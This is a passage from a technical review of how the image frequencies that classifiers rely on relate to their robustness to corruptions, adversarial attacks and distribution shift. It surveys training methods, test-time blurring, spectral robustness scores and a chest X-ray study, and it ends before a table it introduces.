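Low-pass filtering cut the ordinary network's accuracy on the spurious set from 100% to 23.7% and raised it on the jammed set from 0% to 31.8%, so fine detail appears to help the network classify spurious images but mislead it on jammed ones. The radius-50 filter used for the jammed images lowered accuracy on the common set to 85.1%. Zooming in on the centre of the images also raised accuracy on the jammed set and lowered it on the spurious set, which suggests that many misleading details are near the edges.

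The choice of sets guarantees the direction of these changes, because one set starts at 0% accuracy and the other at 100%. Many of the images may also be borderline cases, whose predicted class changes after almost any alteration. Filtering the uninformative images would be a useful comparison. If the ordinary network recovered far fewer of them, that would strengthen the case that fine detail caused the jammed errors.

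To test whether the misleading detail works on its own, the team combined the high frequencies of jammed images with the low frequencies of common ones. If the detail alone caused the error, the ordinary network should often have given the new image the jammed image's wrong label, but it did so for only 0.17% of random pairs. When the team split jammed images and put the same parts back together, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time, so the procedure did not cause the low rate.

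Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail misleads a network only when it lines up with particular structures in the image, a dependence they call spectral-spatial locking. The test may overstate how completely the effect disappears when the detail is grafted onto other images. Both networks classified those images correctly, so many probably contained strong evidence for the right class. The detail would be more likely to mislead a network if it were grafted onto borderline images.

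A power spectrum records only the strength of each wave, so it would miss an effect that depends on phase, the position of one wave relative to another. Take a strip of four pixels made by adding a slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) to a fast one (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The sum is (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), a single bright pixel on a darker background. Moving the fast wave along by one pixel reverses its signs, and the sum becomes (0.5, 0.5, −1.5, 0.5), a single dark pixel on a brighter background. The two strips have the same strength at every frequency and differ only in phase, but a classifier that detects bright spots would accept the first and reject the second.

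A low-pass filter keeps the phase of the waves it leaves in place, so it can reveal the effect on individual images, which an average over all images would hide. The radius-50 filter corrected about 680 jammed images but caused errors on about 4,900 common ones. A developer who recorded only overall accuracy would conclude that the network needed the fine detail.

Finding the affected images would not remove the problem. When the team cropped 2% from the edges of every image and enlarged the rest to the original size, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images left the set, but 873 others entered it, raising the total slightly to 2,275. With crops of up to 8%, the set stayed about the same size while its overlap with the original kept shrinking. Zhang and colleagues saw similar turnover with mild low-pass filtering and on six other datasets. This is evidence against a fixed list of bad images, though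 borderline cases would also produce this turnover.

Membership in the jammed set also depends on which two networks the team compares. Across 17 adversarially trained networks, each paired with an ordinary one of the same design, the jammed set contained 3.1% to 5.3% of the images. Sets from networks that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training shared 40% to 47% of their combined images, while sets from different designs typically shared less than 15%. Some of the disagreement may be unrelated to robustness, since two ordinary networks with different starting weights would also disagree on some images. A jammed set found for one network is therefore a poor guide to which images a network of another design will get wrong.

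## Training changes that shift frequency reliance

If a change in training shifts which image frequencies a network relies on, and its robustness then changes as that shift predicts, this is evidence that the frequency profile helps explain why the network fails. Comparing finished networks can't establish this, because they usually differ in other ways too. Most methods for shifting the profile also change other things, so the strength of the evidence depends on the details of each experiment.

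### Better with noise, worse with fog

The simplest method is to add Gaussian noise to the training images. Yin and colleagues compared a network trained this way with four others: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, one whose input images pass through a low-pass filter, and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. They removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations because the test includes those corruptions. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, with the latter averaged over five severity levels.

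| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 60 | 86 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 | 88 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 85 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 95 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 86 |

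Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both helped against noise and many kinds of blur, but hurt performance in fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues explain this by the frequency spectrum of the difference between each corrupted image and the original. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Blur mostly removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones.

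The linear case explains why training with noise would shift a network's reliance towards low frequencies. Noise that adds the same variance to every wave has the same effect as weight decay does in the calculation by Godfrey and colleagues. It shrinks the weights most on the waves that vary least across the training images, which in photographs are the high-frequency ones. The network learns to depend on the low-frequency waves, which the noise obscures least and fog changes most.

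Average accuracy across corruptions can hide a large loss on one of them. Training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy by 6 points but nearly tripled the error on foggy images, from 10% to 28%. The mean corruption error, a standard score, divides the error on each corruption by a reference network's error before averaging. With the ordinary network as the reference, scored at 100, training with Gaussian noise scored 98, adversarial training 108 and AutoAugment 64 (lower is better).

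The low-pass filter produced the same trade-off, and it is a more direct test because it shifts frequency reliance without adding noise. On ImageNet, a mild high-pass filter reversed the trade-off, raising accuracy in fog from 57% to 65% and under low contrast from 44% to 49%, while lowering it on Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%. But on CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption.

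The account works less well at low frequencies. Training on noise with fog's spectrum lowered accuracy on the benchmark's artificially fogged images, even though it improved the heat map at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, where photographs have little power, but needs low ones. They also tested networks on a corruption left out of training, after training them on nearly all the others. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog.

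Later experiments confirm the harm from Gaussian noise but show that it depends on how the network is trained. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) again found that training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on noise corruptions and reduced it on weather and digital ones, but adversarial training did better on corruptions overall. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tuned the noise carefully and matched the best previous result on ImageNet-C. According to *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021), a fixed noise level can be a poor choice because networks may memorize it and then generalize badly to other noise.

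### Penalising the gradient

Krishnamachari and colleagues tried to change the frequency profile directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss. To make a network sensitive mainly to low frequencies, they minimised

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k,$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual classification loss, $N$ is the height of the image in pixels and $P_k$ is the share of the squared input gradient at radius $k$ in the spectrum. For a 32-pixel image, this penalises everything beyond radius 5. Other versions of the penalty favour middle or high frequencies, or an even spread.

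The team trained networks on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on corruptions at the second of five severity levels. The table gives percent accuracy. The comparison left out noise, so the table has no column for it.

| Training | Uncorrupted | Defocus blur | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Low frequencies, λ = 1 | 83.8 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
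| High frequencies, λ = 0.5 | 87.3 | 60.4 | 68.9 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| High frequencies, λ = 1 | 86.9 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 41.8 | 38.1 |
| Even spread, λ = 0.5 | 88.5 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 53.0 |
| Even spread, λ = 1 | 85.5 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 40.5 | 42.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8 | 38.8 | 55.4 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial | 81.8 | 58.4 | 65.5 | 13.7 | 18.5 |

The low-frequency penalty improved accuracy on blurred images, as the theory predicts. But it also slightly improved accuracy in fog and low contrast, rather than reducing it. Adversarial training also concentrates the gradient at low frequencies, yet it cut accuracy in fog from 44.6% to 13.7%. A developer who knew only that both networks favoured low frequencies could not have predicted this difference. Some of adversarial training's harm in fog must therefore come from something other than the frequency profile.

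Doubling the strength of the even-spread penalty lowered accuracy in fog by 19 points, to below that of the ordinary network. Choosing a penalty also requires some knowledge of the images the network will be used on. Krishnamachari and colleagues recommend using labelled examples from the new conditions or, if there are none, guessing which frequencies will matter there.

On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency penalty made the network rely more on low frequencies, as intended. Under a harsh low-pass filter of radius 5, the network scored 78.3%, compared with 18.6% for the ordinary network. Its heat map also shifted, with most errors at low frequencies. But accuracy on uncorrupted images fell from 94.9% to 87.1%.

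The penalty acts on shares, which ignore the size of the gradient, so a network could lower it by becoming more sensitive to low frequencies instead of less sensitive to high ones. Anyone who uses such a penalty should check the size of the gradient as well as its profile.

*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) favoured low frequencies in another way, by encouraging low-frequency activations inside a CIFAR-10 network. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 68.3% to 68.6%, and accuracy on uncorrupted images fell by 0.6 points. On impulse noise, where a low-frequency bias should help, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 45.9%. In the texture tasks studied by Şirin and colleagues, removing high frequencies mostly made little difference to accuracy on corrupted images.

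### Adding waves to the training images

A developer can train a network to withstand disturbances at every frequency instead of favouring one band. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) did this in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* by extending AugMix, which passes an image through several random chains of operations, such as rotation and shearing, and blends the results with the original. They included a new operation that adds a single wave of random frequency, direction and strength to the image.

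On CIFAR-10-C, training with waves alone cut an ordinary network's average error from 27.0% to 18.1%. Adding waves to the full AugMix cut the error only from 10.9% to 9.9%, because the network could learn most of the same things from ordinary transformations. At the highest corruption severity on CIFAR-100, the waves improved accuracy by more than ten points for several types of noise and digital corruption, but reduced it for contrast and impulse noise.

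Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, developed a version that works at the scale of ImageNet, called Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA). For each training image, it works as follows:

1. For each colour channel $c$, pick a frequency $f_c$ and a direction $\omega_c$ at random, each uniformly over its range.
2. Pick a strength $\sigma_c$ from an exponential distribution, so that weak waves are common and very strong ones rare.
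3. Add the wave $A$ to the channel, and clip the result to the permitted range of brightness: $x_c' = \text{clip}(x_c + \sigma_c A_{f_c,\omega_c})$.
4. Run both the wave-covered image and an ordinary version through the network, and train on the average of the two losses.

Many networks rescale their internal signals using running averages over the training images. Wave-covered images would distort those averages, so AFA keeps a separate set for them. Without this separation and the second loss, a ResNet18 on ImageNet gained only 0.4 points on ImageNet-C instead of 3.0, so the waves account for only part of the benefit. Training takes about twice the usual computation.

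The table gives percent accuracy for two networks. ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC contain other artificial corruptions, ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-v2 is a newly collected set of test photographs.

| Network | ImageNet | C | C-bar | 3DCC | R | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 68.9 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 34.9 | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| ResNet18 with AFA | 68.2 | 35.9 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 32.8 | 63.7 |
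| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 70.8 |
| ResNet50 with AFA | 76.5 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 46.2 | 38.1 | 72.0 |

The gains extend to corruptions outside the training set, though C-bar is an easier test for AFA because two of its ten corruptions consist of sine waves, like those used in training. The gains were 2 to 5 points on the 3D corruptions, which imitate effects such as depth and camera movement and are less similar to the training waves.

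The gains are much smaller on natural shifts. Accuracy on ImageNet-v2 rose or fell by about as much as ordinary test accuracy, so AFA seems to have given no extra benefit on the new photographs. Results on ImageNet-R were mixed for these two networks. A small transformer did better, gaining 3.4 points on ImageNet-R while its ordinary test accuracy rose by only 0.5.

Vaish and colleagues found that AFA also improved the networks' heat maps, especially at middle and high frequencies. Heat maps and robustness improved together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer an explanation for robustness that doesn't involve frequency. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if an augmentation produces images all around each original, training finds a flatter minimum, where small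 changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that this gives a better guarantee on shifted data. In their tests, augmentations that produced many images close to the original improved robustness most consistently. The same explanation could apply to AFA, because its strengths are mostly small and its images would also lie close to the originals.

Stronger baselines also weaken the case for designing augmentation around frequency. AFA lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet50 from 76.7 to 68.0 on ImageNet-C and from 79.4 to 69.4 on C-bar. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.5 and 66.1 for a ResNet50 trained with a modern general-purpose recipe. Adding the paper's own method to that recipe lowered the scores to 61.5 and 65.0. Early in training, the method finds the first-layer filters whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted, and replaces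 the other filters with flipped and shuffled copies of them. Without the modern recipe, however, the method improved C-bar by 1.2 points, far less than AFA did.

Gains on artificial corruptions may not carry over to real weather, whether or not a method uses frequency. Yang and colleagues tested six networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Their method improved the standard score by 3.0 to 6.3 points on artificially corrupted scenes, but on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness the change ranged from −0.3 to +3.8 points. *FOUND* (2025) tested a frequency method for object detection that mixes the amplitudes of two training images' frequencies. Applying it to every image harmed detection in fog, but applying it half the time matched the original detector's accuracy in fog and improved accuracy by 2.1 points on rainy nights and 3.1 points at rainy dusk.

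### Using known shortcuts to design the training data

For DFM-X, Wang and colleagues first trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found the small set of frequencies it relied on for each class. They then trained new networks on data in which a fixed share of the images kept only the frequencies that mattered for some other class. A truck image might keep only the frequencies that the first network used to recognise cats. Those frequencies then no longer point to a single class, so the new network has to learn from a wider range.

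When half of the training images were filtered, a new ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 77.5% to 81.4%, and its accuracy on uncorrupted images barely changed. The network improved against both noise and adversarial attacks without training on either. Its error fell by 22% on noise and 5% on blur. Under projected gradient descent attacks with changes of up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 45.9%.

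This is the best evidence among these methods that a diagnosed frequency pattern can guide a repair, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis. Random masks that removed the same number of frequencies might have worked as well, since they would also force a network to classify images from partial information. Repeating the search for dominant frequencies after training would show whether the shortcuts had gone. The results cover only CIFAR-10 and corrupted versions of it, so they don't show whether the method helps with natural distribution shifts.

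DFM-X also didn't reliably help when combined with other augmentation. For a ResNet34 with AugMix, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 83.7% to 86.4%. For a ResNet18 with AugMix, it raised accuracy by one percentage point but made the mean corruption error slightly worse, because it improved results on noise but worsened them on blur, weather and digital corruptions.

### Blurring images at test time

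A developer can also shift frequency reliance without retraining by blurring images before the network receives them. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* to find out why Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, made unusually human-like errors. Other researchers had credited its generative training, but Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its inputs to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes high frequencies.

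They used a benchmark in which people had seen distorted pictures for 200 milliseconds and sorted them into 16 categories. Its main measure, error consistency, asks whether a network and a person get the same images right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

If both are right 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of images by chance. Agreement on 80% of images would then give $\kappa = 0.375$. Another measure, shape bias, uses pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. It is the share of decisions that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture.

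| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

OpenCLIP is trained on images and captions, without a generative objective. Shrinking or blurring its inputs made its errors more human-like than Imagen's, so generative training isn't needed to explain Imagen's result. Blurring had a similar effect on almost all the other models tested.

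The team chose the amount of blur that scored best on this benchmark, which could inflate the result. They also learned a filter from the same images they tested it on, and it scored 0.38. A filter based on 1979 measurements of human contrast sensitivity scored 0.365. It approximates what people can see in a brief glimpse, and its result is more convincing because the team didn't fit it to the benchmark's answers.

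Because the network's weights stayed the same, this is unusually clean evidence that high frequencies caused many of its errors unlike people's. But blurring lowered the network's accuracy on the distorted images from 78% to 72%. Wolff and colleagues argue that some loss is unavoidable, since a network that is right more often than people cannot make all of their mistakes. For a developer, human-like errors and robustness are separate goals, and a filter that helps with one can harm the other. Blurring also removes much of the texture from an image, so the higher shape bias doesn't mean that the network learned to prefer shape.

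### Training on the diagnostic

A heat map tests a network on images with added waves, so if the network trained on such images, a good result partly reflects familiarity with them. The table shows how much this matters in Soklaski and colleagues' results. Values are percent error, and the heat-map column is averaged over all waves at a strength of 2.

| Dataset and training | Uncorrupted images | Heat map | Common corruptions |
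|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.7 | 46 | 27.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 5.1 | 28 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix with waves | 5.2 | 9 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 25.5 | 74 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-100, AugMix | 24.2 | 58 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-100, AugMix with waves | 24.9 | 31 | 34.8 |

On CIFAR-10, AugMix lowered the heat-map error by 18 points and the corruption error by 16. Adding waves lowered the heat-map error by another 19 points but the corruption error by only 1. The corruption error had less room to fall by then, since a network is unlikely to do better on corrupted images than on uncorrupted ones. But the waves also removed a smaller share of the remaining error above the uncorrupted level, less than a fifth on common corruptions compared with more than four-fifths on the heat map. The proportions on CIFAR-100 are nearly the same.

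Soklaski and colleagues also tested the network on waves kept out of training, using a new phase and strengths up to twice the training maximum. Its average error on CIFAR-10 was still only 19%, compared with 53% for AugMix alone. The network had therefore learned to resist waves in general, but this brought little extra resistance to other corruptions. The researchers ask how reliable the Fourier perspective is, and whether resistance to single waves implies resistance to corruptions made up of many waves.

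Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer a general reason for this. They measured how similar an augmentation is to a corruption by comparing their average effects on the last hidden layer of a network. The distance is that between the corruption and the most similar example that the augmentation produces:

$$d = \min_{a} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|.$$

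Here $a$ is a sampled augmentation, $c$ a sampled version of the corruption, and $f$ the average change in the hidden layer. The team trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, this distance and the network's error had a rank correlation above 0.6. For example, shifting an image sideways and overlaying the copies helped against motion blur because the result looks blurred. Excluding the exact test corruption from training therefore doesn't make the test independent.

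A few training examples similar to the test perturbations can be enough to make the test misleading. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. By the same logic, adding waves to only a small fraction of the training images could be enough to lower the errors shown in a heat map.

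C-bar uses corruptions unlike those in the original benchmark, and several augmentations that had done well on the original lost much of their advantage on it. A developer who trains on waves needs a similar check, with corruptions that resemble neither the waves nor the other training images. A good heat map is stronger evidence when the network never trained on waves, as with Yin and colleagues' AutoAugment network, though that network was still less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

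## How well spectral scores predict failures

A developer could use a spectral score to choose the network least likely to fail, or to flag inputs that a trained network is likely to get wrong. Researchers have tested both uses, but mostly by checking whether scores correlate with failures rather than by fixing a threshold and using it to predict them.

### Channel width and robustness

Subramanian and colleagues tried to predict other traits of a network from its channel, the range of image frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition. Across 76 networks, the channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity to noise together explained 51% of the variance in shape bias, the preference for shape over texture. Width alone explained 29%, and networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias.

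Explaining 51% of the variance reduces the typical error only to $\sqrt{1-0.51}$, or 70%, of what a developer would get by guessing the average for every network. Shape bias is also not itself a failure, so a developer would need further evidence that it predicts one.

To measure robustness, the team attacked each network with projected gradient descent on 1,000 ImageNet images. Across all the networks, only peak noise sensitivity had a significant relationship with accuracy under attack. The three properties explained 66% of the variance among the adversarially trained networks, but these were all versions of one ResNet-50, trained at ten strengths starting at zero.

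In a series like this, anything that changes steadily as the training gets stronger will correlate with robustness, including ordinary test accuracy, which fell gradually along the series. The developer would also already know the training strength. With ten networks and three properties, even random numbers would explain a third (3/9) of the variance on average.

Within the series, the more robust networks had wider channels. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's channel to match the human one might make it more robust. When Shao and colleagues later pushed networks towards the human band, robustness did not improve and in some cases fell.

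Shao and colleagues found a 0.98 correlation in brain-guided networks, which looks more promising. The frequency profiles they used barely changed when they varied the strength and type of attack. But they obtained each profile from input changes that had already fooled the network, and a developer who has run those attacks can measure robustness directly instead of predicting it.

### A score tuned to the answer

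The I-ASIDE method divides the credit for a classifier's predictions among eight frequency bands. Luo and colleagues turned the result into a single robustness score by giving lower bands more weight. If $p_i$ is the rescaled share of band $i$, from 0 for the lowest to 7 for the highest, the score is proportional to

$$\left|\, \sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.75^i \, p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.75^i \,\right|.$$

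The lowest band has a weight of 1 and the highest a weight of 0.13. A network that uses all bands evenly scores zero.

The score correlated with published corruption errors on ImageNet-C. It also correlated with how much the predicted probability of the correct class changed under two adversarial attacks, white noise and blur. However, the team set the score's weight to 0.75 because that value gave the best correlation with robustness. Tuning one weight is unlikely to produce a strong correlation by itself, but it makes the reported correlation stronger than it would be on new networks. A fair test would choose the weight using some networks and measure the correlation on others.

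The absolute value in the formula can also make the score misleading. A network relying entirely on the lowest band would get 0.55 before the final rescaling, and one relying entirely on the highest would get 0.32. The second network would therefore appear more robust than one that used every band evenly, which contradicts the score's assumption that low frequencies are the safe ones.

Luo and colleagues compared designs ranging from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers. Newer designs are usually more accurate on both ordinary and corrupted images, so the score may partly reflect ordinary accuracy.

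They also used I-ASIDE to study wrong labels, training three kinds of network on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, after randomly reassigning between 20% and 100% of the labels. The more labels they reassigned, the more evenly the networks used the frequency bands. This could be a sign of memorization, but untrained networks also use the bands evenly, so it may only mean that a network has learned little that is useful. Ordinary test accuracy would also show that.

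### Forty-eight versions of one network

Comparing different architectures can produce a correlation between spectral score and robustness that is useless for choosing between training methods. Suppose every transformer in a study has a spectral score of 0.8 and 60% accuracy under attack, while every convolutional network has a score of 0.5 and 40% accuracy. The score correlates perfectly with robustness because architecture is a confounder that affects both. But if a developer has already chosen a transformer, this correlation can't help them pick the safer of two training methods.

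In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) removed this confounder by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. None used data from outside ImageNet. They included 15 networks trained adversarially, 12 trained with altered images and 10 trained with improved general recipes.

Their low-frequency bias score measures how much of its accuracy a network keeps when a low-pass filter removes the rest of the image:

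$$B_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c} \frac{\text{accuracy on images filtered at cutoff } c}{\text{accuracy on unfiltered images}}, \qquad c = 10\%, 20\%, 30\%, 40\%.$$

The cutoff applies to each direction of the spectrum, so these filters keep only about 1% to 16% of the frequencies. The high-frequency bias score is the same average taken over high-pass filters. Dividing by ordinary accuracy prevents a network from getting a high score just because it is more accurate overall.

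Across all 48 networks, those with higher low-frequency scores tended to have better adversarial robustness, but the score had no meaningful correlation with any other measure. Networks with higher high-frequency scores tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs, corrupted images and artistic renditions, but less adversarially robust. Most of the accuracy gain came from having some ability to use high frequencies, and beyond a certain point accuracy stopped rising or fell.

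Gavrikov and Keuper are wary of the high-frequency result. Even the highest-scoring network recognised only about 9% of images from those frequencies alone. They suggest that the better results could come from frequency shortcuts in the datasets, but think it unlikely that such different datasets all contain the same shortcuts.

The trends also depended on how the networks were trained. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a moderate low-frequency score were the most robust to attack, and robustness fell as scores rose further. Among the other networks, those with higher scores did better on everything except ordinary photographs. A correlation over the whole collection therefore depends partly on how many networks of each kind it contains.

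The table compares seven of the networks, all with ordinary accuracy of 75% to 78%. SwAV first learns from unlabelled images, and the four methods below it in the table alter the training images. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Low-frequency score | High-frequency score | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
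|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.01 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 18.4 |
| SwAV | 0.43 | 0.01 | 75.3 | 41.5 | 14.8 |
| PixMix (90 epochs) | 0.67 | 0.03 | 77.4 | 51.9 | 22.3 |
| PRIME | 0.71 | 0.13 | 76.9 | 55.3 | 30.8 |
| NoisyMix | 0.75 | 0.01 | 77.1 | 54.2 | 50.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 0.84 | 0.09 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 40.4 |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.67 | 0.00 | 75.6 | 41.7 | 46.9 |

The low-frequency score does better in this accuracy range than the overall result suggests. Excluding those with adversarial training, the collection has 13 networks in the range, which were trained in the ordinary way, on altered images or with unlabelled images. Among these 13, the score has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with both ImageNet-C accuracy and accuracy under attack. Ordinary accuracy could not have separated these networks so well.

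Mild adversarial training is an exception to this pattern. It gives the same low-frequency score as PixMix, but accuracy is 10 points lower on ImageNet-C and more than twice as high under attack. To interpret a network's score, a developer would therefore have to know how the network was trained. The low-pass test also resembles blur, one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so part of the correlation comes from overlap between the two tests.

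The high-frequency score is less useful for comparing these networks. NoisyMix and ordinary training both score 0.01, yet NoisyMix is 13 points more accurate on ImageNet-C. PRIME scores 0.13, but its ImageNet-C accuracy is only about a point higher than NoisyMix's.

### Repeating the channel test

Gavrikov and Keuper also repeated the channel measurements on their 48 networks, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at each noise setting instead of about 30 as in the original test. With 30 images, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, enough to shift the point at which a network appears to fail. They also required the networks to choose among 1,000 classes instead of 16, and measured accuracy relative to each network's score on the grey, low-contrast images without noise.

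The last change was necessary with 1,000 classes. Without it, every adversarially trained network counted as failing in every band, and the fitted curve gave each one a channel more than 11,000 octaves wide, even though the test covers only seven octaves.

With the corrected measurements, the centre of the channel did not correlate with any kind of generalization. Most peak noise sensitivity values were 1, so that measure barely distinguished the networks. Networks with narrower channels tended to be more accurate on ordinary and corrupted images, while those with wider channels tended to be more adversarially robust, but these trends came mostly from the adversarially trained networks. When Gavrikov and Keuper applied the original procedure to their collection, they found a reasonable correlation only among the adversarially trained networks.

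They also found that shape bias, which the channel had seemed to predict best, predicts failure poorly. Networks that favoured shape more strongly were less accurate on ordinary photographs. One network trained only on pictures with altered textures had a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.21 for an ordinarily trained network, but scored slightly lower on ImageNet-C (39.8% against 41.1%).

Ordinary accuracy was a strong alternative to all of these scores as a predictor. Across the 48 networks, its correlation with the other benchmarks averaged 0.79, excluding the attack and a set of pictures with altered textures.

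### Networks that beat their test accuracy

Researchers can test whether a score adds anything to ordinary accuracy by first subtracting the performance on shifted data that accuracy already predicts. Networks with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on shifted data, and after suitable rescaling the relationship is often close to a straight line. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the line's prediction. If networks with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 60% on a set of new photographs, one that scores 66% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

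In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) looked for properties that could explain why some networks are more accurate on shifted data than their standard test accuracy predicts. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with 50% to 95% of their weights removed, and 66 ImageNet networks, 33 of which were blends of the original and fine-tuned versions of three CLIP models.

One of their tests involves both image frequency and function frequency. The team gradually replaced the strengths of the waves in one image with those from another, but kept the position of each wave. This keeps edges in place, so a person can still recognise the original object. The team recorded each network's predictions at 100 points along the way and took their Fourier transform to measure the function frequency. A robust network's predictions should vary slowly as the image changes. The team also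 counted how many steps it took for the network to change its answer.

These scores explained the effective robustness of the CLIP blends better than ordinary accuracy did. However, the blends form three series in which the mixture changes gradually, so other properties that change with it could correlate with effective robustness just as well. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no known measure is consistently the best predictor, or even a strong one, across all the networks and types of shift.

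Ordinary accuracy did not always predict performance on corrupted images either. On CIFAR-10, it often predicted performance under changes in brightness and contrast, which mainly affect low image frequencies, but not under pixelation or Gaussian or impulse noise, which affect middle and high frequencies. For one family of methods for removing weights, higher ordinary accuracy could even go with worse performance on images with high-frequency corruptions. Spectral scores could help most in such cases, but a developer would need to know which corruptions to expect.

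The same confounding problem appears with more recent designs. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) compares ConvNeXt and Swin with older networks. Across ten of its classifiers, robustness to noise has a rank correlation of 0.95 with robustness to high-pass filtering, 0.93 with robustness to low-pass filtering, and 0.91 with ordinary accuracy. ConvNeXt, for example, did best on all three robustness tests and had the joint-highest ordinary accuracy. With only ten networks, such small differences between the correlations do not show that the filtering tests add anything beyond ordinary accuracy.

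### X-rays with unusual spectra

Researchers can also use a spectrum to predict which inputs a network will get wrong. Halimi and colleagues did this for chest X-rays, using only the image's spectrum. They trained classifiers on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset to detect three conditions: atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They tested them on held-out CheXpert images and on three other datasets: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, PadChest from Spain and a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

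For each X-ray, they averaged the strength of the waves on each ring of the spectrum to get a profile from low to high image frequency. The distance between two profiles $P_i$ and $P_j$ is

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \text{corr}(P_i, P_j).$$

This distance compares only the shapes of the profiles, so doubling the strength of every wave doesn't change it. Grouping by ordinary distance, which also depends on overall strength, worked little better than random grouping.

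The team pooled the four datasets, grouped images with similar profiles into 2 to 10 clusters, and measured the classifier's AUROC on each cluster. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The standard deviation of AUROC was consistently larger across clusters than across random groups, sometimes nearly twice as large. This held for all three conditions and for three network designs, and also when the random groups matched the clusters in size and share of positive cases.

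In a further test, Halimi and colleagues clustered the images with a method that leaves unusual ones in very small clusters. They then combined all clusters of fewer than 10 images into one outlier group. The table gives the AUROC for each full dataset and for its outliers.

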